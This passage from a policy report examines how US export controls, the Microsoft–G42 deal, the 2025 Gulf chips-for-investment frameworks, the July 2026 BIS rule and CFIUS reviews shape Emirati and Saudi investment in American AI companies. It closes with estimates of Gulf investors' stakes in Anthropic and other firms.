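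Nobody has released the text. The public has learned of its terms, and of G42's related promises, a little at a time:

| Assurance | How it became public |
|---|---|
| Both companies will follow American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI | Microsoft's announcement, April 2024 |
| G42 will check who its customers are and won't let Chinese companies train AI models on Microsoft's technology | Microsoft executives' comments to Reuters, May 2024 |
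| Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London | Microsoft executives' comments to Reuters, May 2024 |
| G42 won't use the technology for surveillance, and needs Microsoft's permission to share it with other governments or militaries | Press reports, September 2024 |
| G42 will remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese holdings | G42's own statements |

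The last promise may not be in the contract. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) treats the removal of Huawei equipment and the sale of the Chinese holdings as voluntary decisions outside the agreement, but FDD reports that the Biden administration held up Microsoft's investment until G42 promised to remove the equipment. Both accounts can be right if G42 made that promise to American officials separately, in which case the promise that mattered most to Washington is in a document even more obscure than the contract.

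Enforcement of Microsoft's agreement with G42 is unusual. A joint committee of the two companies, rather than a government agency, is supposed to check compliance every quarter. If G42 broke the terms, Microsoft would have to punish a business that it partly owns and whose board includes Microsoft's president. The American government's main remedy is to refuse export licences.

Congress had little part in any of this. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Reuters that the executive branch still hadn't given Congress a comprehensive briefing. In the same article, *Microsoft, G42 deal could transfer key US chips and AI tech abroad*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described a possible second phase of the deal in which Microsoft could send G42 advanced chips and the weights of AI models.

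McCaul and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, wrote to Sullivan on 10 July, objecting to moving quickly on such a sensitive transfer "without Congressional consultation" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They asked for an official intelligence assessment of G42's links to the Chinese state before any technology went to G42, and for a briefing before officials approved the second phase. They also mentioned numerous productive conversations with Microsoft, so the two chairmen got at least some of their information from the company. The public record doesn't show whether any member of Congress read the agreement, or whether the intelligence agencies wrote the assessment.

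### Pre-approved data centres

In September 2024 the Commerce Department began letting foreign data centre operators apply to become "validated end users", to which suppliers could ship chips under a general authorisation instead of individual licences. Officials would first examine an applicant's security and work with its government on safeguards. Emirati officials told the CSIS researchers that the scheme was promising, because they wanted rules that would outlast a change of president. A year later, Chavez found no sign that any Gulf operator had been approved.

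Instead, the administration made a one-off decision that same month to allow advanced chips into a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE, with limits on access and use. G42 supplied the building, and Microsoft operated the cloud inside it.

G42 was building three data centres for Microsoft with room for roughly 80,000 to 90,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and it told the CSIS researchers that it hoped eventually to build 10 to 100 times as much capacity as the Microsoft agreement covered. Every step towards that needed American permission. Under Biden, the known conditions for permission were distance from China and better security. The Trump administration added investment in the United States as a condition. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that by July 2026 the administration had agreed to let G42 buy the most advanced chips without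 limit.

### How much outsiders could verify

The pressure arguably worked. G42 representatives told the CSIS researchers that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although one admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. Microsoft is not neutral, because it wanted the deal to succeed, but this is still the best evidence that G42 kept any of its promises. The researchers also toured a data centre and found nothing to contradict the claim that its security matched normal American commercial standards, but they doubted that those standards would be enough against a hostile government.

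The evidence that the UAE as a whole had turned away from Chinese technology is much weaker. The state telecoms company e& kept working with Huawei, and CSIS lists e& as the owner of 40% of Khazna, the company building Microsoft's data centres. CSIS judged the transfer to Lunate to be more of a reorganisation than a true divestment. It also found it suspicious that China, which has retaliated against other countries for removing Huawei equipment, did not complain publicly. The silence could reflect a private understanding, but China may just have wanted to protect a trading relationship worth more than $80 billion a year.

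American pressure seems to have worked best where officials had something to withhold and someone could check compliance in person. G42 needed chips, and a visitor can see whether Huawei servers have been removed. It is harder to check whether ownership has changed when the same man oversees both the seller and the new manager.

Intelligence officers were best placed to judge G42, and they may have disagreed with each other. The CIA's work in Abu Dhabi reportedly eased suspicions of the company, but Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that some Pentagon officials doubted it would ever fully separate from China. McCaul and Moolenaar did not lead the intelligence committees, so members of those committees may have already seen evidence that the two men were still requesting.

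## Chips in return for investment: the agreements and rules of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration offered to let the Gulf states have large numbers of advanced AI chips in return for heavy investment in American industry, including data centres. Congress didn't have to vote on the bargain. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 had already given the executive branch the power to license exports, and no appropriation was needed because the Gulf money would go to private projects instead of the Treasury.

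The 2018 act forbids the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. Investment in a privately owned data centre isn't a fee, because the government never receives it. Officials could therefore ask for far more in investment than they could have charged for a licence.

### The $1.4 trillion pledge

Sheikh Tahnoon met President Trump in the Oval Office on 18 March 2025, about two months after an investment vehicle he backed had bought nearly half of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Three days later, the White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025) announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing in the United States over ten years.

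The $1.4 trillion pledge is hard to take literally. It comes to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's GDP. The deals announced alongside it had stated values of about $126 billion, or 9% of the pledge. Of that, $100 billion was the upper target of the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which MGX shares with American companies. That target includes borrowed money. Reuters reported in *UAE commits to $1.4-T US investment, says White House* that the White House did not explain how the UAE would reach the total, and that only an investment by Emirates Global Aluminium appeared to be completely new.

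Official figures for what the UAE already owns in the United States differ widely. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) puts Emirati direct investment at $35 billion in 2023. BIS's July 2026 export rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register), puts it at over $1 trillion. Direct investment normally means a stake of at least 10% in a business, so the larger figure probably includes the ordinary shares and bonds that Emirati funds have bought for decades. Without an agreed starting figure, outsiders can't work out how much of the $1.4 trillion would be new money.

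### The May 2025 framework and matching investment

The bargain became more specific on 15 May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's public statement of the framework, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long. The United States agreed to support a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, beginning with 1 gigawatt. The two governments also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and to set up a working group within 30 days.

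Those four paragraphs include neither the number of chips nor the UAE's matching investment. The White House separately described a UAE commitment to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cites unnamed sources who said the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* gives G42's share as 20%, or 100,000 chips a year. Most of the rest would presumably go to American companies operating in the UAE.

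A current AI chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, counting its share of cooling and networking. At that rate, 500,000 chips would use about 1 gigawatt, so the reported quota would fill the campus in about five years.

The matching commitment matters most for American AI capacity, but its published wording leaves open how much the UAE must spend. If the match is by capacity, as the White House described it, a full campus in Abu Dhabi would oblige the UAE to back 5 gigawatts in the United States. At a common industry estimate of around $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips, the total would be about $250 billion, five times what MGX raised for its main fund. But the UAE only has to "finance" the American data centres, and the White House didn't specify how large a share it must provide. If a 10% stake in a site counts as financing the whole site, the UAE could meet the commitment for about $25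 billion.

Other sources describe the match in money. Middle East AI News refers to equivalent investments, which could mean that the UAE has to match only what its own investors spend in Abu Dhabi. American companies may pay for much of the equipment there, so that obligation could be much smaller. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had issued the first licences to Nvidia after Emirati officials made plans for dollar-for-dollar investment in the United States. If so, American officials did hold back chips until they saw progress on investment, and they measured the match in dollars rather than gigawatts.

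The agreement also had security terms. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, American companies would operate the data centres, and the computing capacity would be reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The two governments would also tighten identity checks on customers.

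These terms were meant to keep chips from China. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, raised two other worries in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*. The first was that Gulf subsidies could attract data centres that American companies would otherwise build at home, and the second was that Washington would have less control over chips thousands of miles away. Matching investment partly addresses the first, since data centres in Abu Dhabi are supposed to bring more capacity to the United States, but it doesn't address the second.

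### The Saudi agreements

The link between chips and investment is looser in the Saudi case. On 13 May 2025 Saudi Arabia committed to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). American companies announced deals with Humain the same week. Nvidia would start by shipping 18,000 chips for a 500-megawatt data centre, which would use only about 7% of its power. AMD announced a $10 billion partnership, and Amazon and Humain planned to spend more than $5 billion on an "AI zone" in the kingdom.

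Axios reported that BIS issued guidance that week saying the Commerce Department still had to approve the deals, so these announcements did not themselves permit exports.

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House that November and raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion. The two governments also signed a memorandum of understanding on AI that offered Saudi Arabia access to American systems and included measures to protect the technology. The public summaries contain no matching formula like the UAE's. The closest equivalent was the Saudi company DataVolt's plan to invest $20 billion in American data centres and energy.

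### Licences and deliveries

During the same visit, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That was about a third of G42's reported yearly share. The UAE's ambassador called the decision a milestone and linked it to Emirati investment in American data centres (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

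The rest of the framework moved slowly. The working group held its first interagency meeting in March 2026, ten months after the agreement, and the first chips under the partnership reached the UAE in May, according to Middle East AI News. Nobody has published the size of that batch, but the UAE almost certainly received far fewer than 500,000 chips in the first year.

Accounts of the campus's capacity also differ. In May 2025, the *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* projected that 200 megawatts would be ready in 2026. Middle East AI News later gave 250 megawatts, while the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500, a tenth of the planned total.

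UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership* lists the American participants in a working group meeting as the departments of State, Commerce, Energy, War (formerly Defense) and Treasury, and a White House office. The Treasury chairs CFIUS, so it leads security reviews of Emirati investments while helping to carry out an agreement meant to encourage them.

### How binding the agreements are, and how much is public

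| Commitment | Legal form | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| UAE's $1.4 trillion, March 2025 | Political pledge | A press release with a few example deals |
| Saudi Arabia's $600 billion, later almost $1 trillion | Political pledge | White House fact sheets |
| US-UAE framework, May 2025 | Agreement between the two executives, not a treaty | A four-paragraph statement and separate official summaries |
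| US-Saudi AI memorandum, November 2025 | Memorandum of understanding, not a treaty | Official summaries |
| UAE export rule, July 2026 | Binding federal regulation | The full text |

The White House referred to a signed AI agreement with the UAE, while the Commerce Department wrote only that the two governments had "agreed to establish" a framework. It is unclear whether the signed document creates legal obligations or contains terms that the summaries omit. A treaty would have needed the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, but presidents make most international agreements without submitting them to the Senate as treaties.

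Congress may have received the framework's text anyway. Under the Case-Zablocki Act, the State Department must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of new international agreements every month. Since 2023 the requirement has also covered non-binding documents that could significantly affect foreign policy, which the department must normally publish too. The framework seems important enough to qualify, but the public record doesn't make clear whether the department treated it that way. Receiving the text would let members check what the UAE had promised but would not give them a vote.

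### The July 2026 export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned part of the bargain into law on 10 July 2026. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), it credited the UAE with supporting American security interests, including in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). BIS added that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments.

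American export rules sort countries into groups. BIS moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, which face restrictions on exports related to chemical and biological weapons and missiles, to A:5, one of the most favoured groups. The Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) licence exception lets exporters send some military, space and other sensitive goods to A:5 countries without individual licences.

The new grouping could have freed AI chips for every Emirati buyer, because BIS mostly enforces its chip licence requirement only for certain D groups and for companies with headquarters in China and some other countries. Instead, BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted a list of approved recipients:

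| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Other sensitive goods under STA? |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications | No |
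| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, unless BIS adds them | No, unless BIS adds them |

Approving the Emirati armed forces goes well beyond the campus agreement of May 2025, which reserved computing capacity for cloud companies. The rule also sets no limit on how many chips an approved recipient can buy, and it doesn't require exporters to count their shipments towards any quota the two governments agreed on in 2025.

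Matching investment isn't a condition of the rule either. If the UAE fell behind on its investments, Nvidia could still lawfully ship chips to G42 without a licence until the approval ended. BIS would have to change the rule or let the approval lapse to stop the shipments.

That makes the April 2027 deadline the clearest remaining source of pressure on G42. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that G42 and Core42 would have to apply again if they did not "become U.S. companies" by then. It didn't define the phrase, so G42 might only need to move its headquarters, or Americans might have to own most of it. The binding text is stricter than the explanation, because the approval expires automatically unless BIS issues a new notice, even if G42 has become an American company. Expiry would stop new licence-free deliveries, but it wouldn't remove chips that G42 had already installed.

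BIS can also add other companies to the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on an application, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments normally help review export licences, but the rule doesn't require the commerce secretary to consult them about the list. Once a company is on the list, officials no longer review each shipment, so they have fewer chances to notice a problem.

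The law firm Steptoe warns that exporters still need a licence if they know the chips are for certain prohibited uses or users. Everyone who counts as an end user of a licence-free shipment must also be on the list. But BIS has generally treated renting out computing time as a service rather than an export, so a customer who uses G42's chips remotely may not count as an end user.

G42 is testing a system to deal with this gap. The UAE Embassy says the software uses cryptography to track every workload on G42's American chips and lets American partners see in real time who is using them. If it works, officials would learn much more about customers than they can from shipping records. But the main public description of the system comes from the Emirati government, and G42 takes part voluntarily.

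BIS made all these changes without asking for public comment, since the 2018 export law exempts such rules from the usual procedure. It classed the rule as "not significant" for White House regulatory review and estimated that companies would file about 50 fewer licence applications a year, though a single licence can cover tens of thousands of chips. Congress did not have to approve the rule, and some members responded by trying to restrict it.

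### Whether the rule helps MGX

The rule helps MGX as a buyer of chips, because BIS wrote in its explanation that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. This is a statement of policy, so BIS could drop it more easily than it could remove a company from the list. Latham & Watkins reads it as a sign that BIS may favour other Emirati companies in the same way, without listing them.

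MGX can't rely on its owners' approvals. The Abu Dhabi government owns about half of MGX's management company, but the approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations. G42 owns the other half, but BIS extended approval to subsidiaries only for the American companies. The only G42 subsidiaries it named were Core42 and G42 Cloud Technology.

BIS also indirectly reduced the number of Emirati investments that investors must file with CFIUS. The critical-technology test for compulsory filing depends on whether the American company would need a licence to export its technology to the investor. Two licence exceptions, STA and TSU (which covers certain software and technology), can remove the duty to file, and BIS made both easier to use for the UAE.

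Suppose MGX bought 2% of an American company that makes controlled satellite equipment and received a board seat. Before the rule, MGX would have had to file with CFIUS if the equipment needed an export licence for the UAE. A company on the STA list might now be excused, but MGX isn't on it. The promise of favourable review doesn't remove the duty to file, because the exporter still needs a licence even if BIS is likely to grant it. MGX would be excused only if the technology qualified for TSU or another exception that CFIUS accepts.

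The test also applies to anyone with at least 25% of the investor's votes. If Ithildin is right about MGX's ownership, Mubadala and G42 are both well above that level, and neither is approved for STA. So MGX might still have to file because of its owners, even if BIS added it to the list.

It is less clear whether G42 would have to file before taking a stake in an American AI chip designer. G42 no longer needs a licence to receive AI chips and some related technology, so it could argue that it wouldn't have to. But if Sheikh Tahnoon's private group holds a quarter or more of G42's votes, the export test would also apply to that group, which isn't on the list.

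All this probably changes little for MGX's investments in AI developers. Most developers probably come under CFIUS's rules because of the personal data they hold, and the critical-technology test doesn't apply to that data.

### The America First Investment Policy and the Known Investor Program

The framework's promise to ease Emirati investment fitted a policy Trump had already set. The White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), his memorandum of 21 February, welcomed money from allies and partners, "some of whom have tremendous sovereign wealth funds". Investors would get more access to sensitive American businesses the further they kept from China and other adversaries. Trump ordered a fast-track process for chosen partners and quicker environmental reviews for any investment above $1 billion. He also said the United States would keep encouraging passive stakes, which come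 without votes, board seats or access to unpublished technology.

The memorandum also called for mitigation agreements to generally consist of specific tasks that a company can finish by a set date, instead of permanent duties. This would save companies money, but it suits some risks better than others. A company can finish removing a piece of equipment, but it must keep an investor away from a developer's technical files for as long as the investor holds its stake.

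A president can use a memorandum to direct officials within existing law. CFIUS must still assess each deal separately, and only Congress can change the statutory deadlines.

The Treasury announced the fast track in May 2025, the same month as the framework, and later called it the Known Investor Program. An investor would answer a long questionnaire before it had a deal to submit, so that CFIUS would already know about its owners, managers and partners when it filed. The Treasury began with a pilot for a sample of frequent filers from different countries. Their answers are confidential, and the Treasury hasn't named the participants in its public request for comments.

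That request, in the Federal Register (2026) of 9 February, contains 15 proposed conditions for joining. The most important for a Gulf fund are these:

- The investor has submitted at least three separate deals in the past three years. CFIUS must have cleared at least one, or ended a short-form case without a conclusion.
- It expects to submit another within a year.
- CFIUS has not told it in the past five years that it gave materially false information or broke an important term of a mitigation agreement.
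- No adversary government owns more than 10% of it or can appoint one of its directors.
- None of its directors or officers is a national of an adversary country or mainly based in one.
- As far as it knows, it doesn't use equipment or infrastructure from companies on certain American restricted lists.

Neither state ownership nor investments in China disqualify a fund, though the questionnaire asks about the investments. The condition on equipment could be awkward for Emirati investors, because Huawei is on one of the lists and the state telecoms company e& has kept working with it. A fund whose offices depended on a network with Huawei equipment might have to explain why that didn't count as using Huawei's infrastructure.

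The Treasury would also ask for the name of everyone with more than 5% of the investor, and details of its limited partners and frequent co-investors. It wants to know how the fund's appointed directors share information about the companies whose boards they sit on. Gulf funds resisted in 2023 when CFIUS asked to see their internal books. The program would ask for some of the same information, but it would be voluntary and offer easier reviews in return.

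Emirati investors file with CFIUS so often that some probably meet the condition on past deals. MGX may be one of them, but CFIUS doesn't publish filings by investor. MGX could count its subsidiaries' deals towards the required three, but not Mubadala's.

Comments closed on 18 March 2026. Fitzgerald reported that in September an official still expected the program to begin the following year, so Gulf funds can't use it yet unless they are in the pilot.

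### The argument over faster reviews

The case for the program is that CFIUS spends a lot of time collecting information again about investors it already knows. It approved more than 90% of the covered deals it reviewed over the past five years, and about 70% in the first stage. If CFIUS had this information in advance, more deals might avoid a second stage, saving time and money, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Department Provides Additional Information, Requests Feedback on CFIUS Known Investor Program*. Officials could then spend more time on investors they know less about.

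Law firms doubt that investors will save much time. Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the Treasury doesn't currently expect to change the legal timetable. HSF Kramer says that many frequent investors already get a decision within 30 or 45 days, and that CFIUS will still have to study the American company and any co-investors who aren't in the program. Sidley's *US Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a Fast Track CFIUS Known Investor* (2026) says it is unclear whether the benefits would justify the work of applying.

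These doubts are persuasive for simple deals. A sovereign fund with a complicated structure might gain more, since examining its ownership and ties to other governments can take up much of a review. But CFIUS also most needs up-to-date information about such funds. A fund could take on new partners after completing the questionnaire, and the Treasury has not yet decided how often participants must update their answers.

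The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, supports the program's aim but thinks it addresses the wrong problem. Swift and Soh (2026) argue in their comments to the Treasury, *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, that hidden ownership is a greater problem than slow approvals. An investor that volunteers its records is probably not the one to worry about, while an adversary can set up an American shell company and never file. One of their examples is Fosun, a Chinese group that bought an insurer of American intelligence officers in 2015. CFIUS examined the purchase only after Fosun had gained access to the insurer's records.

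One of Swift and Soh's three recommendations is that the government enforce a law requiring companies to disclose their real owners. The Treasury has exempted more than 99% of the companies that they say Congress meant the law to cover. Enforcing it would help CFIUS find hidden investors, but it would reveal little about MGX, whose links to Abu Dhabi are well known.

Swift and Soh's second recommendation is to use the Commerce Department's list of non-market economies to decide which investors are eligible. They argue that state-owned companies and state-directed capital can pose a strategic risk even when their home country isn't a formal adversary. The argument could apply to Gulf sovereign funds, but no Gulf state is on the list, so the change wouldn't affect them unless the department added one. Swift and Soh also want to exclude investors from countries that help adversaries evade sanctions.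 They mention Turkey, Singapore, Myanmar and South Africa but not the UAE, even though the Treasury has sanctioned many UAE-based companies for trading in Iranian oil.

Swift and Soh's third recommendation, which would matter most for AI, is that Congress let CFIUS review some greenfield investments, including those near sensitive sites and those in industries where filing is already compulsory. Depending on how Congress defined those industries, CFIUS could then examine a new data centre that a Gulf fund built for itself. The Known Investor Program wouldn't bring such a project under review, because it only changes how CFIUS handles deals it can already review.

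## Where the money went, 2024 to 2026

Gulf funds were buying into American AI before the 2025 agreements gave them a diplomatic reason to. In March 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold $884 million of shares in Anthropic, and a subsidiary of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi fund, bought about $500 million of them. The money went to FTX's creditors and didn't pay for any chips or data centres.

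Most later deals are harder to follow because companies usually announce the total size of a funding round and a list of investors, but not how much each one invested.

### Pledged, committed and spent

Published figures also mix pledged, committed and spent money. The UAE's $1.4 trillion is a pledge, which nobody can enforce. The $49 billion in MGX's first fund is a commitment, so MGX doesn't have all of it yet, although press reports call it "raised".

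Varghese reports that the fund closed $4 billion above its target and had already invested in 14 companies. MGX hasn't published how much of the $49 billion it has used. Some of the money comes from outside the Gulf, and some will go to companies outside the United States. According to Dina, MGX has explored a deal for DayOne, a data-centre company based in Singapore.

The same problem affects a larger figure, the more than $100 billion of AI-focused capital that ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, announced in September 2026. Dina (2026) points out in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* that ADGM described the sum in one place as deployed and in another as held by entities in the zone. Held capital may not have been invested yet. MGX's fund, which makes up roughly half of the total, closed only that summer, and new funds normally call their money over several years, so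 "held" is probably more accurate. ADGM's category also includes a reinsurance agreement.

### The main investments

| Investor | Target | Date | Whole round or deal | Investor's own share | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala subsidiary | Anthropic (FTX's shares) | March 2024 | $884 million | About $500 million | None known |
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | Not public | None known |
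| MGX | Vantage Data Centers | Probably 2024 | Not public | Not public | Minority stake and, reportedly, a board seat |
| MGX | Stargate | January 2025 | $500 billion planned | Reportedly $7 billion or less | Not public |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | Not public | None known |
| MGX and Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | Not public | None known |
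| Humain | xAI | Same round | $20 billion | $3 billion | None known |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | Reportedly hundreds of millions of dollars | None known |
| MGX | OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | Less than $12 billion | None known |
| MGX and Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | Not public | None known |
| MGX, with partners | Aligned Data Centers | July 2026 | About $40 billion, including debt | Not public | Joint ownership |
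| MGX | Anthropic's stock-market listing | November 2026 | $81.3 billion | Not public | Probably one vote a share |

MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round but must have supplied less than a tenth of the money. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had agreed to provide $110 billion, which left about $12 billion for MGX and all the other investors.

MGX also co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people, that MGX was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars. The round later grew, and MGX may have invested more than it first planned. If it invested $900 million, it provided 3% of the round.

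Anthropic first took money directly from a Middle Eastern sovereign fund in September 2025. It named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor in that round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that the fund invested again in May 2026. Unusually, Humain announced its own contribution, $3 billion to xAI. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so xAI's investors now hold shares in SpaceX.

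Stargate is a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX to build $500 billion of American data centres over four years. MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia, told Essaid (2025), in *MGX, AIP and BlackRock’s GIP to acquire Aligned Data Centres*, that Stargate is "an initiative" and not a company. MGX therefore doesn't own a share of a $500 billion business. Even $7 billion would be 1.4% of the planned spending.

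MGX has a larger role in data centres. With the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) and BlackRock's infrastructure arm, Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), it completed the purchase of Aligned on 21 July 2026. Aligned Data Centers (2026) reports more than 6.4 gigawatts of operating and planned capacity across 51 campuses in the United States and Latin America. The $40 billion price is an enterprise value, which includes the company's debts, so the buyers paid less than that for the shares, which they bought from funds managed by the Australian group Macquarie and its co-investors. At closing, the buyers committed a further $5 billion in new money for construction.

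MGX's reported stake in Vantage, which is building sites for Stargate, attracted less attention. The Information cited unnamed sources and gave no price. Neither the stake nor the board seat has been confirmed.

### How much of Anthropic Abu Dhabi owns

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed its first day at $97.17. At that price, MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on its stake, an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg. The stake must have been worth more than that, because the gain doesn't include what MGX paid.

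Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), a machine-written summary of TechCrunch's reporting, puts the company's value at that price at about $1.5 trillion. At the closing price it was therefore:

$1.5 trillion × 97.17 ÷ 83 = about $1.76 trillion

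A stake worth more than $20 billion is more than 1.1% of that.

Singapore's sovereign fund GIC provides a useful comparison. It paid just over $4.5 billion across three rounds and owns about 1%, which was worth $17.6 billion at the close. Its gain was therefore about $13.1 billion. If MGX bought at similar prices, its figures would be:

- amount paid: $4.5 billion × 20 ÷ 13.1 = about $6.9 billion
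- value of the stake: $20 billion + $6.9 billion = about $27 billion
- share of the company: $27 billion ÷ $1.76 trillion = about 1.5%

The estimate depends heavily on when MGX bought. If it bought mostly in May 2026 or at the listing, it would have had to spend much more than $6.9 billion to gain $20 billion, and its stake would be larger.

Abu Dhabi's combined stake in Anthropic could be about twice as large as MGX's. Hussain Sajwani, a private Dubai property developer, also bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares. He paid $50 million in 2024 and now values them at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. If Mubadala's subsidiary paid a similar price and kept all its shares, they would be worth about $30 billion. In that case, MGX could not have taken over the whole holding at its original cost, because MGX's gain is only $20 billion. It isn't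 clear whether Mubadala has since sold any of the holding.

### The Gulf share of American AI spending

No official figure exists, so any estimate relies partly on assumptions. The estimate below counts new money in 2026 from the deals in the table. It leaves out the price of Aligned's existing shares because that money went to the previous owners.

| Where the money went | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
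|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 billion | $6 billion | Up to half of the $12 billion that MGX and smaller investors supplied |
| Anthropic | $1 billion | $10 billion | High figure assumes $7 billion from MGX and $3 billion from Qatar |
| xAI | $3 billion | $6 billion | Humain's $3 billion, plus up to $3 billion from MGX and Qatar |
| Aligned's expansion | $1 billion | $3 billion | Between a fifth and three-fifths of the new $5 billion |
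| Total | $6 billion | $25 billion | |

In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and equipment. This figure is a reasonable proxy for American AI spending. It includes some projects abroad and some unrelated to AI, but leaves out other companies' spending.

- Low estimate: $6 billion ÷ $650 billion = 0.9%
- High estimate: $25 billion ÷ $650 billion = 3.8%

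Gulf investors probably supplied 1% to 4% of the total. Undisclosed deals, loans and passive stakes in American-run funds would raise that figure. But even if MGX had spent its whole $49 billion fund on American AI in one year, it would have supplied only 7.5%.

Borrowing lets Gulf investors finance more data centre construction than their own money would cover. AIP hopes to fund $100 billion of projects with $30 billion from investors and the rest from debt. At that ratio, $3 billion for Aligned would support $10 billion of construction, and the high estimate would rise to about 5%.

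A few percent of the total can still matter to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have relied on investors, but no single fund can meet their needs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy and rent computing capacity at roughly $800 billion. MGX's whole first fund would cover about 6% of that.

### What a shareholder in Anthropic can vote on

Before listing, a company must file a description of its business and shares with the SEC. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

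| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote a share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Generally none |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to have no financial interest in the company | Elects a majority of the board |
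| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The listing offered only Class A shares (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026), so the shares MGX bought in it carry votes, and its older shares probably do too. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares. Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026).

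Those non-voting stakes slightly increase the weight of everyone else's votes, but the founders' share reduces that weight much more. If MGX owns 1.5% of Anthropic, all in Class A, it has about 2% of that class and about 1% of the general vote, because Class A has 49.9% of that vote. Even if a Gulf fund bought every Class A share, the founders could outvote it on general matters, and it couldn't choose most of the directors.

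Investors can also gain influence by contract. Google may tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). MGX isn't publicly known to have a similar agreement.

### Could CFIUS review the Aligned purchase?

The answer depends mainly on whether a foreign investor gained control of Aligned. The contract between the buyers would settle that, but they haven't published it.

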